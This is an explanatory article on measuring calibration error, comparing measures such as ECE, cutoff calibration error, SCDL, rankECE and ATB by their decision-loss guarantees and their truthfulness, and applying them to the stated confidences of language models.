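The rain example is artificial, since no sensible forecaster would encode perfect knowledge in the second decimal place. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) examines how much the discontinuity affects published results, and first works out when true ECE can jump. With finitely many possible inputs, this can happen exactly when some inputs share a prediction but the true probability is above it for some of them and below it for others. A small change can then separate these inputs, and their errors stop cancelling.

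The study's own measure, logit-smoothed ECE, removes the jumps by adding noise. A classifier computes a raw score h(X), called a logit, and a function ρ converts it to a probability. The measure adds a random amount ξ to the raw score first, and then takes the true ECE of the noisy predictor:

logit-smoothed ECE = E| E[Y | ρ(h(X) + ξ)] − ρ(h(X) + ξ) |.

The noise smooths the calibration curve, as it does in the method of Ciosek and colleagues.

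Błasiok and colleagues use a toy example to explain how binned ECE can swing between about 0 and 1/2 depending on the number of bins. In half of all cases, the prediction is just below 0.5 and the event never occurs. In the other half, the prediction is just above 0.5 and the event always occurs. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both halves fall in the same bin and binned ECE is about 0. With an even number, a bin edge at 0.5 separates them and binned ECE is about 1/2.

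This did not happen with real image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where binned ECE and logit-smoothed ECE were nearly identical. The study calls these experiments initial and concludes only that the theoretical problems may be avoidable in practice.

This is reassuring about published values of binned ECE, though not about true ECE, which nobody can measure for such models. Binning averages over neighbouring predictions, much as adding noise does, so both methods should give about the same answer if the calibration curve changes little across the width of a bin. The result also fits Kirscher and colleagues' finding that the number of bins hardly changed their rankings of segmentation models.

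As with bin edges, the risk is greater when many cases share the same prediction. Rounding the rain forecasts of 0.74 and 0.76 to the nearest 0.05 would reduce the true ECE from 0.385 to zero, although no forecast would move by more than 0.01. Anyone with the predictions and outcomes can test for this by rounding the predictions slightly, or adding a little noise, and recomputing the score. If the score changes by much more than the predictions did, a continuous measure is safer to report.

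## What does a low score guarantee to someone who acts on the predictions?

People mostly use probabilities to make decisions, such as whether to cancel a flight or treat a patient. Rossellini and colleagues call a calibration measure actionable if a small value limits how much people lose by treating the predictions as correct probabilities. True ECE is actionable, but distance from calibration is not. Cutoff calibration error is actionable in a restricted sense, and researchers disagree about how much the restriction matters.

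### Avoidable loss

Suppose there are only two options, to act or not to act. A false alarm, which means acting when the event does not happen, costs τ. A miss costs 1 − τ, and correct choices cost nothing. If the event has probability q, acting costs τ(1 − q) on average and not acting costs (1 − τ)q. The difference is

τ(1 − q) − (1 − τ)q = τ − q,

so acting is the better choice exactly when q is above τ. With τ = 0.2, for example, a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, and it pays to act on any probability above 20%.

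Someone who trusts the predictions acts whenever p is at least τ. If the predictions are miscalibrated, a different rule may do better. A remapping replaces each prediction with another number before the comparison with τ, using no information about the case except the prediction. The avoidable loss is the average loss from trusting the predictions minus the lowest average loss that any remapping could achieve.

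With τ = 0.5, someone who trusts the twelve rain forecasts acts on cases 7 to 12. That produces two false alarms (cases 9 and 10) and two misses (cases 5 and 6), for an average loss of 2/12, or 0.167. If we treat the twelve days as the whole population, a remapping could match every outcome, so all of this loss is avoidable.

### True ECE limits the loss at every threshold

Take all the cases with prediction p, and let q be the frequency of the event among them. A remapping can help only if p and q lie on opposite sides of τ, since otherwise the person already makes the right choice. If they do lie on opposite sides, switching saves |q − τ| per case. That is at most |q − p|, because τ is between the two. Averaging over all cases gives

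avoidable loss ≤ true ECE.

This holds for every τ, so whoever measures the calibration error does not need to know the users' costs.

The actual loss is often much smaller. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) describe a forecaster who says 40% on half of all days, when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on the other half, when it rains 80% of the time. The true ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or higher loses nothing, because the forecasts and the true frequencies fall on the same side of that threshold. With a threshold of 30%, the same person would take an umbrella on the 40% days, when the 20% chance of rain is too low to justify it, and lose 0.05 on average.

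Or suppose the predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are all about 0.1 too high. At any threshold, only the predictions up to 0.1 above it lead to a wrong choice. They make up a tenth of the cases, and switching to the other choice would save 0.05 on average, so the avoidable loss is about 0.005, a twentieth of true ECE.

For each threshold τ between p and q, the avoidable loss is |q − τ|. Integrating this over those thresholds gives (q − p)²/2, so the avoidable loss averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is exactly half the reliability term of the Brier score. Reliability therefore measures the avoidable loss for a user whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, while true ECE limits the loss for the user with the worst threshold.

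### What cutoff calibration error guarantees

Nobody can verify that the true ECE is small without making assumptions, so Rossellini and colleagues looked for a similar guarantee from cutoff calibration error. They proved that the avoidable loss is at most twice this error if we allow only monotone remappings, which either preserve the order of all the predictions or reverse it.

A remapping that preserves order can do no more than move the cutoff. If it moves the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4, decisions change only for predictions between 0.4 and 0.5, which form a single interval I. The saving there is

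E[ (Y − τ) · 1{f(X) ∈ I} ] ≤ E[ (Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) ∈ I} ],

because every prediction in the interval is below τ. The right side is at most the cutoff calibration error, by definition. The same argument works when the cutoff moves up. So for remappings that preserve order, the limit is the cutoff calibration error itself. The factor of two is needed only for remappings that reverse the order, which can change decisions in one interval on each side of τ.

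For the twelve forecasts with τ = 0.5, the best change is to lower the cutoff to 0.4, which avoids the two misses and halves the loss to 0.083. The saving of 0.083 is well within the cutoff calibration error of 0.167.

### A tiny distance from calibration can hide a large loss

In the earlier rain example, the forecast is 0.74 on every wet day and 0.76 on every dry day, and 75% of days are wet. Someone with a threshold of 0.75 does nothing on the wet days and acts on the dry ones, which is wrong every time. The average loss is

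0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/8.

Swapping the two forecasts would reduce the loss to 0. The distance from calibration is only 0.01, and it could be one millionth without changing the loss. A small distance therefore puts no useful limit on the avoidable loss.

The other two measures give limits that are nearly exact in this example. True ECE is 0.385, just above the avoidable loss of 0.375. With a remapping that preserves order, the best someone can do is act every day or never. Either choice leaves a loss of 0.1875 and so reduces the loss by 0.1875, just below the cutoff calibration error of 0.195.

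Rossellini and colleagues also compared the measures in a simulation with 100 runs. In each run they drew an input X evenly between 0 and 1 and set the true probability of the event to

α(1 − 2X)² + (1 − α)X,

with a new random α between 0 and 1 each time. At α = 0 this is a straight line, and at α = 1 it is a U-shaped curve. They fitted a logistic regression to 500 cases, which suits the line but not the U, and calculated the avoidable loss at τ = 0.35. Runs with a small true ECE or cutoff calibration error tended to have a small avoidable loss. Distance from calibration, which they approximated by smooth calibration error, had a noisy and sometimes negligible relationship with the loss.

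The simulation calculated all three measures from the known true probabilities, so it does not show how well anyone could estimate those measures. It also used a single threshold and one family of curves. The theorems are stronger evidence because they cover every threshold and every population.

### Should the comparison include only monotone remappings?

Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction with an example. Nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%, yet an unrestricted remapping may produce that rule. When predictions are continuous, the best remapping can switch back and forth at every value, and they consider this an unrealistic standard.

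Bairaktari and colleagues object that any choice of permitted remappings is somewhat arbitrary. They add that monotone remappings capture only a general upward or downward bias and miss systematic overconfidence or underconfidence. That seems wrong, because correcting an overconfident model means pulling its predictions towards the middle, which leaves their order unchanged.

A better counterexample is the U-shaped curve in the simulation. Suppose α = 1 and the logistic regression's predictions rise slightly with X but all stay just below 0.35. Someone whose threshold for acting is 0.35 never acts, although the event is common at both low and high X. Acting at both ends would reduce the average loss by 0.12. A monotone remapping can lead the person to act at only one end, which reduces the loss by half as much, so this comparison misses half of the avoidable loss. Acting at both ends would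 be sensible for someone who knew that very low and very high values of X were both dangerous.

The cutoff calibration error still limits the possible savings here. The argument about moving the cutoff applies separately to each interval where decisions change, so a remapping that changes decisions in k intervals saves at most k times the cutoff calibration error. Acting at both ends changes decisions in two intervals, so it saves at most twice that error. The limit becomes useless only when the errors alternate many times, as in the earlier example with 100 bands. If all those predictions are close to 0.5, someone with a threshold of 0.5 could save about 0.1 by exploiting the pattern, although the cutoff calibration error is only 0.002.

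In discussing recalibration, Rossellini and colleagues suggest that errors which break the order are better fixed in the original model. This is good advice for the model's developer, but it doesn't help a user who has only the predictions.

### Calibration decision loss

Many decisions have more than two options, such as how much to bet or what dose to give. Hu and Wu define a measure that covers all of them:

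1. Take a decision with any number of possible actions and payoffs between 0 and 1.
2. For each prediction, choose the action that would have the highest expected payoff if the prediction were correct.
3. Calculate how much the average payoff would rise if each prediction were first replaced with the true frequency of the event.
4. Report the largest such rise over all possible decisions.

They call the result the calibration decision loss and relate it to true ECE by

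(true ECE)² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × true ECE.

The 2 comes from how the payoffs are scaled. The losses τ and 1 − τ for the two kinds of mistake add up to 1. With a payoff of 1 for every right choice and 0 for every wrong one, each kind of mistake loses 1, so the losses add up to 2.

Both extremes can occur. The evenly spread predictions that are 0.1 too high have a calibration decision loss of about 0.01, the square of their true ECE. A forecaster who always puts the chance of rain just above 50%, when it rains on 40% of days, also has a true ECE of about 0.1. Someone who relies on this forecaster and earns 1 for each correct guess will always guess rain and be right 40% of the time. Always guessing dry would be right 60% of the time, so the loss is 0.2. The same true ECE can therefore lead to a very small loss or a large one, depending on whether the predictions are concentrated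 near the threshold at which someone changes their decision.

Hu and Wu give a forecasting method whose calibration decision loss shrinks almost in proportion to 1/√T after T predictions, even when the outcomes may follow any pattern, as in Foster and Vohra's theorem. No method can make true ECE shrink that fast in this setting.

Calibration decision loss is not testable either. True ECE is at most the square root of calibration decision loss, so anyone who could certify that this loss is small could also certify a small true ECE. Bairaktari and colleagues illustrate the problem with a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No prediction repeats in a finite sample, so a remapping could replace each prediction with the outcome that followed it. The sample's calibration decision loss is therefore at least 1/9, no matter how large the sample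 is. They conclude that no measure can both limit this loss for everyone who takes predictions at face value and approach zero on samples from calibrated forecasters.

### Rounding the predictions before acting

In May 2026, Bairaktari and colleagues proposed a way around this result, using a measure called the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL). They keep the full range of decisions and remappings but ask people to round the predictions before using them.

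To compute it, choose a number m and round each prediction at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. Let π_j be the share of cases that end up at j/m, and q_j the frequency of the event among them. Then

SCDL_m = max_i [ Σ_{j≤i} π_j (q_j − (i+1)/m)₊ + Σ_{j>i} π_j (i/m − q_j)₊ ],

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Each i corresponds to a decision threshold between i/m and (i+1)/m. The left sum covers rounded predictions below the threshold for which the event is too frequent, and the right sum covers the opposite error. The final score balances this error against the coarseness of the rounding:

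SCDL = min over m = 2, 4, 8, … of max(SCDL_m, 1/m).

People who round the predictions to the chosen m and then act lose at most four times the SCDL in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, however many actions are available.

For the forecasts of 0.74 and 0.76, SCDL is 1/16, with m = 16. Rounding to sixteenths turns 84% of the forecasts into 0.75 and the rest into 0.6875 or 0.8125. For the person with a threshold of 0.75, this reduces the average loss from 0.375 to about 0.22. Remapping the rounded forecasts could reduce it by another 0.06. The guarantee is much looser, since it only limits this further reduction to four times 1/16, or 0.25. It also covers only the loss that can be avoided using the rounded forecasts, so someone who knew what the original forecasts meant could still reduce the loss to zero.

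With n cases, the estimate of SCDL has an error of order at most (log n)^1.5/√n, without any assumption about the calibration curve. Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that no measure with this kind of guarantee can be estimated with an error of lower order than 1/√n. The table compares how many times as much data each measure needs to halve its sampling error.

| Measure | Whose loss it limits | Data needed to halve the error |
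|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | Anyone who trusts the predictions | No amount is enough |
| Binned ECE, with more bins as n grows | Anyone who rounds first | 8 times |
| Smooth ECE | Anyone who adds noise first | 8 times |
| Cutoff calibration error | Anyone who trusts the predictions, compared with monotone remappings | 4 times |
| SCDL | Anyone who rounds first | Slightly more than 4 times |

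SCDL improves on cutoff calibration error mainly for people with many options. Aaron Roth and Mirah Shi showed that cutoff calibration error also limits swap regret, which is what people could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. Their limit grows with the number of actions, so it is useful for a yes-or-no choice but weak for choosing a dose on a fine scale. The limit from SCDL does not depend on the number of actions.

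The experiments are less decisive than the theory. The four simulated settings mentioned earlier from Bairaktari and colleagues are four values of α in the simulation by Rossellini and colleagues. SCDL varied least from sample to sample in three of them. At α = 0, its standard deviation was 0.003, compared with 0.012 for cutoff calibration error. Some of this stability probably comes from SCDL's definition, since its average at α = 0 was 0.016, or about 1/64, which is one of the fixed values that 1/m can take. On the U-shaped curve, however, SCDL's standard deviation was 0.034, more than twice that of cutoff calibration error.

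They also tested how well the measures tracked the avoidable loss at τ = 0.35 over 200 random values of α. True ECE (estimated with bins), cutoff calibration error and SCDL all tracked it well for the fitted model. They then replaced every prediction p with 1 − p. Cutoff calibration error was still an upper bound on the loss but no longer correlated with it, while SCDL correlated with it moderately and ECE strongly.

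Bairaktari and colleagues attribute this to the best remapping of the flipped predictions not being monotone, but that can't fully explain it. When α is below 0.35, the best remapping reverses the order of the predictions, which Rossellini and colleagues count as monotone. When α is above 0.35, the best rule acts at both ends of the prediction range, for the original predictions as well as the flipped ones. A model that ranks cases backwards is also an unusual test, because most users would notice the problem before measuring calibration.

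### What rankECE adds

The rankECE measure, which averages the products of neighbouring cases' residuals, dates from September 2026. It also comes with a decision guarantee, and people do not have to round. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* considers remappings made up of at most M monotone pieces and proves that for these

avoidable loss ≤ √( rankECE + 8(M + 1)/n ).

With M = 2, this covers acting at both ends of a U-shaped curve, as well as the odd umbrella rule.

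The proof uses the intervals where the remapping can change decisions as bins. A remapping with M pieces has at most 2(M + 1) such intervals, and the saving cannot exceed the root-mean-square calibration error computed with those bins. The paper also proves that, for any choice of bins, rankECE is at least the squared binned error minus 4/n for each bin, so nobody has to know where the intervals are.

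In this inequality, rankECE means the expected value of the sample formula for n cases, so it depends slightly on the sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within √(81 ln(2/δ)/(32n)) of that value. This bound holds for any calibration curve. The main theorems assume that predictions never repeat, but an appendix extends the definition and the main results to ties.

With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.031, so a rankECE estimate of zero guarantees an avoidable loss of at most √(0.031 + 0.0024), or 0.18, for M = 2. An estimated cutoff calibration error of zero guarantees only a loss of at most 0.45 when decisions change in two intervals. But rankECE's limit shrinks more slowly as the number of cases grows, because of the square root. With a million cases, cutoff calibration error gives the better guarantee, with a limit of 0.045 compared with 0.055 for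 rankECE.

For errors that alternate often, rankECE has a clear advantage. Raising M from 2 to 50 increases its limit for 10,000 cases only from 0.18 to 0.27, while the limit from cutoff calibration error grows in proportion to the number of intervals. A guarantee against every possible remapping still requires an assumption. If the gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal varies by at most V, as assumed earlier, the avoidable loss is at most √(rankECE + (V + 1)/n).

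## Can a forecaster lower the score by reporting false probabilities?

With almost every measure described so far, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can lower their expected score on a finite sample by reporting different ones. The simplest way is to give different cases the same prediction. This pools them into one large group, whose observed frequency varies less by chance.

### Merging two predictions into one

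Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 40% on 100 of the next 200 days and 60% on the other 100. An organiser will score the forecasts by binned ECE with ten equal-width bins. Honest forecasts put 100 days in each of two bins. In each bin, chance alone makes the frequency of rain differ from the prediction by 0.039 on average, so the expected binned ECE is 0.039.

If the forecaster says 50% every day instead, all 200 days fall in one bin. Rain is still expected on half of them, and the average gap due to chance is only 0.028. The forecasts no longer show which days were more likely to be wet, yet the expected score is nearly 30% lower. Merging k equally large groups divides the noise by roughly √k, so a forecaster who merges ten bins into one could cut it to about a third.

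A constant forecast can lower the score even if it is wrong on average. Someone who reports 53% every day has an expected binned ECE of 0.037, which is still lower than an honest forecaster's.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that merging all the predictions into their average never raises binned ECE, whatever the outcomes. The merged forecast gets the score that the original forecasts would get with a single bin, and splitting a bin never lowers binned ECE. They prove the same for smooth calibration error and the lower distance from calibration. It also holds for the estimated cutoff calibration error, because the intervals searched include the one containing every case.

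The rankECE measure has no upward bias, but a forecaster can push it below zero. On the 200 days, they could report 200 slightly different values close to 50%, chosen so that the two kinds of day alternate when the values are sorted. Neighbouring errors would then have opposite signs, and the expected score would be about −0.01, compared with 0 for honest forecasts.

### What makes a measure truthful

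Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues introduced truthfulness, which these measures lack, in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024). A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected score by reporting them.

The definition of a truthful report depends on when the forecaster sees the outcomes. In the batch setting, the forecaster commits to all the predictions before any outcome is known, and the outcomes are independent. In the sequential setting, the forecaster predicts one case at a time and sees each outcome before making the next prediction. The truthful report is the probability of the next event given everything that has happened so far. A sequential forecaster has more ways to lower the score with false reports, because later predictions can offset chance gaps between earlier predictions and outcomes.

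Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve. A measure that is always zero is truthful, and so is the Brier score. But the Brier score is not a calibration measure, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster's score does not approach zero as the number of cases grows. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore also require a measure to be complete and sound. In Hartline and colleagues' version, a measure is complete if the expected score of any calibrated forecaster shrinks to zero with more data, and sound if the expected score of any miscalibrated forecaster does not.

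### The averaged two-bin error

Hartline and colleagues found the first measure that is exactly truthful, complete and sound in the batch setting. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB:

1. Pick a boundary t at random between 0 and 1, and put the cases with predictions below t in one bin and the rest in another.
2. Add up the residuals in each bin and square each sum.
3. Add the two squares and divide by n².
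4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

To see why honesty is optimal, take any bin and write q_i for the true probability of case i. The expected squared sum of its residuals is

E[ (Σ (y_i − p_i))² ] = (Σ (q_i − p_i))² + Σ q_i(1 − q_i).

The squared term on the right comes from the forecaster's errors and is zero for honest predictions. The remaining term is noise, which has this simple form because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances. The total noise over all the bins is therefore the same however the cases are grouped, so a forecaster gains nothing by regrouping them.

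Ordinary binned measures can reward false reports for one of two reasons. The squared version divides each bin's squared sum by the number of cases in the bin, so every extra bin adds noise. Binned ECE uses absolute values, so each bin's noise grows with the square root of its variance. On the 200 days, the two honest bins each have a variance of 24, and √24 + √24 is more than the √48 from putting all the days in one bin.

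The table gives the expected scores for the 200 days.

| Measure | Honest 40% and 60% | Always 50% | Always 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE | 0.039 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Squared binned error | 0.0024 | 0.0012 | 0.0021 |
| ATB | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0021 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.251 |

Smooth calibration error comes close to being truthful here, and Hartline and colleagues note that it is approximately truthful for batches in general.

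Honesty ties with "always 50%" under ATB only because 50% is exactly right on average for this set of days. If each day were equally likely to be of either kind, the expected ATB would be 0.00125 for the constant forecast and 0.0012 for the honest one. Hartline and colleagues prove that when the cases are a random sample, honesty is always strictly better. For any calibrated forecaster, the expected ATB equals the expected Brier score divided by n, so the more informative of two calibrated forecasters has a slightly lower expected ATB.

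ATB removes the reward for merging, but it gives little reward for knowledge. The difference of 0.00005 in the example is small compared with the standard deviation of the constant forecaster's score, about 0.0018, so chance would determine which of the two forecasters scores better in almost any single comparison.

### Why two bins are enough

ATB uses only two bins at a time, but it averages over every boundary between them, so two errors that cancel in the same bin show up when the boundary falls between them. It also has no bin edges to choose, and it changes without jumps, by at most 6d when the predictions move by d on average.

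The calculation needs only the running sums of residuals in order of prediction. Each possible split gets a weight equal to the distance between the predictions on either side. For the twelve rain forecasts, ATB is 0.0034, well below the 0.015 expected if those twelve probabilities were true.

ATB is closely related to smooth calibration error because any weight function that changes slowly with the prediction is a mixture of step functions, each of which jumps at a single boundary. The limit on the weight function's slope prevents any narrow range of boundaries from dominating the mixture. If we replace the squares in ATB with absolute values and divide by n instead of n², the result is always between two-thirds of the smooth calibration error and six times that error. For the twelve forecasts, it is 0.060, twice the smooth calibration error of 0.030.

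The absolute version is not truthful, however, and squaring makes ATB values hard to interpret. A forecaster with an ATB of 0.0001 can have a smooth calibration error of up to 0.021.

Hartline and colleagues' proof covers any bins that depend on the predictions but not on the outcomes, so squared binned error with equal-mass bins is also truthful if the software breaks ties at random. Because all its bins have the same size, dividing by that size doesn't reward merging. The proof does not extend to the square root of this error, which most software reports, or to the monotonic sweep, which uses the outcomes to choose the number of bins.

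A forecaster scored on top-label confidence can also lower the score through the choice of top answer. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, show that applying a truthful binary measure to the top confidence is not enough to prevent this. If each question has 100 possible answers and the best one has a 50% chance of being right, a forecaster could spread the probability evenly, so that the nominal top answer has a confidence of 1% and is right 1% of the time. This is calibrated and has far less noise, since 0.01 × 0.99 is much smaller than 0.5 × 0.5. Their correction adds the share of wrong top answers, divided by n, which makes the expected score 0.75/n for the honest forecaster and almost 1/n for the other.

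### Repairing the record as outcomes arrive

Haghtalab and colleagues give a sequential example in which a forecaster gets a perfect score by reporting false probabilities. In weather terms, the days come in groups of three. The first has a 50% chance of rain, the second is certain to be dry and the third is certain to be wet. An honest forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 days, it will rarely rain on exactly half of the 100 uncertain days, so the honest forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.013.

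A dishonest forecaster also says 50% on the first day. If it rains that day, they say 50% again on the second day, knowing that it will be dry. If the first day is dry, they say 50% again on the third day, knowing that it will rain. Either way, each group adds one wet day and one dry day to the 50% forecasts, so the ECE is exactly zero.

The trick also works without such a pattern. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that whenever the outcomes are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the honest forecaster's summed smooth calibration error grows at least as fast as √n, up to a constant factor, while a strategic forecaster can keep it below a power of log n.

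One remedy is the subsampled smooth calibration error, which makes the forecaster unsure which errors will count. It keeps each case with probability one half, computes the smooth calibration error on the rest, and averages over all such selections. A forecaster can no longer reliably cancel an earlier error, because a selection may include the error and leave out the correction. The expected score of honest forecasts is then at most a constant multiple of the lowest anyone could achieve. The theorem that proves this does not give the constant, so it doesn't rule out a sizeable gain from reporting false probabilities on a particular series.

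### Why exact truthfulness is impossible in a sequence

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, August 2026) proved that no sequential calibration measure can be exactly truthful, complete and sound, even if the outcomes are independent.

The argument is easiest to follow for a measure that ignores the order of the cases. Suppose ten days with a 50% chance of rain are followed by ten days that are certain to be wet. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten days are all dry. If that happens and the forecaster honestly switches to 100%, the record will contain ten forecasts of 50% with no wet days among them. Continuing to say 50% would instead produce twenty forecasts of 50% and ten wet days, which looks perfectly calibrated. With enough days, any complete and sound measure must give the dishonest record the better score. The forecaster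 can therefore lower the expected score by lying only in this situation.

For measures that take order into account, the proof changes a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one, one day at a time. The expected score must rise at some step, and that step reveals a history after which the forecaster can lower the expected score by reporting a false probability.

Such histories can be extremely rare, so the unavoidable gain may be negligible. Over 20 days, the guaranteed gain in the coin-flip version is about two ten-millionths of the difference between the expected scores of the calibrated and miscalibrated records. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures for which the relative advantage of lying is at most exponentially small in long series. They subtract a threshold from the smooth calibration error, set negative results to zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score.

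The measure treats any smooth calibration error below the threshold as zero, apart from the small Brier term. One permitted threshold is n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 cases and 0.03 for a million. Lower thresholds are possible but weaken the guarantee. The measure is a good answer to the theoretical question, but it is poor at detecting modest errors in a sample of ordinary size.

Gokul and colleagues cite two related impossibility results. Mingda Qiao and Eric Zhao showed in 2025, as Hartline and colleagues describe it, that no exactly truthful measure for a sequence of forecasts can limit the loss of everyone who acts on them, relative to the best single action. Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved in 2026 that exact truthfulness conflicts with completeness and soundness, using a stricter definition of truthfulness that lets outcomes depend on one another.

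Under that stricter definition, Gokul and colleagues also calculate a limit on how well an exactly truthful measure can distinguish correct forecasts from wrong ones. If it rains on 75% of days, the expected score for always forecasting 50% can be at most three times that for always forecasting 75%, however long the series is. So if the expected score for the correct forecast approaches zero as the series grows, the expected score for the wrong one must too.

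### When the incentive matters

A score should reward honest predictions when forecasters can change what they report in response to it. Suppose a competitor has made 50 predictions at 70% and only 30 came true. They can lower their calibration error by also reporting 70% for the next 17 events they consider certain, which would bring the observed frequency up to about 70%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, each of those false reports would add 0.09 to the total, while an honest 100% would add nothing if the event happened. The Brier score gives forecasters no incentive to misreport, whether they predict in sequence or in a batch, so it is the safer basis for prizes, with calibration error reported alongside it as a diagnostic.

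Training a network to minimise the metric creates the same incentive, even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a batch of 128 cases has true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and is scored by binned ECE with 15 equal-width bins. A network that had learned every true probability would score about 0.1 on average, while one that always output 0.5 would score about 0.035. If binned ECE were the whole training objective, it would therefore push the network towards the useless constant output. Adding an accuracy-based loss would push the other way, but the calibration term would still favour giving different cases the same probability. Choosing among many training checkpoints or recalibration methods by their binned ECE is a milder form of the same problem.

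The predictions of a finished model are already fixed, so an auditor measuring them doesn't have to worry about false probabilities being reported to lower the score, as long as nobody tuned the model on the same measure.

Comparing several fixed models is harder because their chance levels differ. A model that spreads its predictions over many bins has more noise than one that gives nearly the same prediction every time, so the less informative model can get a lower binned ECE even when nobody tries to game it. Lu and colleagues looked for this effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, after temperature scaling. With the standard top-label measures, changing only the number of bins, for example from 5 to 2,000, could reverse the relationship between calibration error and accuracy. With the truthful versions, more accurate models had lower calibration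 error throughout.

The result of this comparison depends partly on the experiment's design. With 2,000 bins and 5,000 test pictures, each bin holds two or three pictures on average, so noise dominates the standard measures. For nearly calibrated models, the truthful measures mostly track a proper score such as the Brier score, so their agreement with accuracy is expected. Their stable rankings show which model predicts better, but that model may not have the smaller calibration error. Lu and colleagues also warn that their ranking guarantees may fail for substantially miscalibrated predictors, and name language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning as a likely case.

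## What do these measures show about language models?

On hard questions, most language models are so overconfident that almost any measure of calibration error would detect it. On easier questions and in forecasting, the better models have calibration errors of only a few percentage points, and chance could explain many of the published differences between them.

### Where the probability comes from

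A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "C" can be used as the model's confidence in answer C. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of variants such as "A", "A." and "a", since these all stand for the same answer.

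Many companies offer their models only through interfaces that hide token probabilities. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100* (also titled *Rescaling confidence*), describe how researchers therefore turned to asking models to state their confidence as a number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines a reasoning model's stated confidence as its estimate, given after its reasoning and answer, of how likely the answer is to be correct.

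Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and use the share of matching answers. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) compared this method with stated probabilities for five models forecasting 100 real events. They asked each yes-or-no question ten times and took the share of yes answers as the probability. Repeated asking gave worse Brier scores than stated probabilities for all five models. ECE was worse for three models and slightly better for two.

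Estimating a model's confidence from how often ten of its answers agree gives only a coarse result. A model that answers yes 80% of the time will answer yes ten times in a row in about 11% of cases, and the estimated confidence is then 100%. Agreement also measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that always makes the same mistake is assigned 100% confidence.

### What counts as the outcome

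Measuring calibration error requires deciding whether each answer is right. This is easy for multiple-choice questions and for forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Moore and colleagues had two people judge each free-text answer and a third settle disagreements. For Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, OpenAI's o3-mini model compares each response with the correct answer.

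Proofs are harder to judge. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 problems in theoretical computer science, used two AI verifiers to check the same proofs. For one way of generating proofs, the verifier based on GPT-5.5 accepted a proof for 84 problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted one for 72. The measured accuracy therefore differs by three percentage points, and the measured overconfidence would differ by the same amount.

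### Most stated confidences are round numbers

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) recounts early work by Miao Xiong and colleagues, which found that most of the confidences language models stated were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Newer models still tend to state round numbers. Dai and Wang tested six models on about 3,100 questions about exam subjects, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common confidence values accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Reasoning models may vary their stated confidences more. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 61.1% of their confidences were multiples of five, compared with 91.4% for other chat models.

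When a model states its confidence in round numbers, binned ECE is sensitive to the position of the bin edges. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Dai and Wang report an ECE for GPT-5.2 of 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. They give the difference between 10 and 20 bins as about 13%, but these figures differ by 24%. With 10 equal-mass bins, ECE is 0.051. GPT-5.2 stated 95% confidence for about 408 of the 1,000 answers, so equal-mass bins of 100 have to separate answers with the same stated confidence.

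Repeated values make calibration easier to test. No finite sample can guarantee a small true ECE for a predictor that never repeats a value, but GPT-5.2 used only 23 distinct confidence values on these questions. Of the answers with a stated confidence of 95%, 89% were right. This six-point gap is more than five times the standard deviation expected from chance, and finding it requires no bins or assumptions about the calibration curve. Searching all intervals is also easy, since 23 values form only 276 intervals.

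Rarely used confidence values remain a problem. GPT-5.2's three most frequent values covered 83% of the answers, and the other 20 values averaged about eight answers each. For eight answers with a confidence near 80%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.11 between confidence and accuracy.

Any wrong answer given with 100% confidence shows miscalibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100% on 68% of the questions in the study, and only 79% of those answers were correct.

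### Results on very hard questions

The leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* reports the root-mean-square calibration error of models' stated confidences, in percentage points. A useful baseline is the error of a model that always states 100% confidence, which equals 100 minus its percentage accuracy.

| Place on the leaderboard | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
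| 1 | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |
| 2 | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
| 3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| 6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
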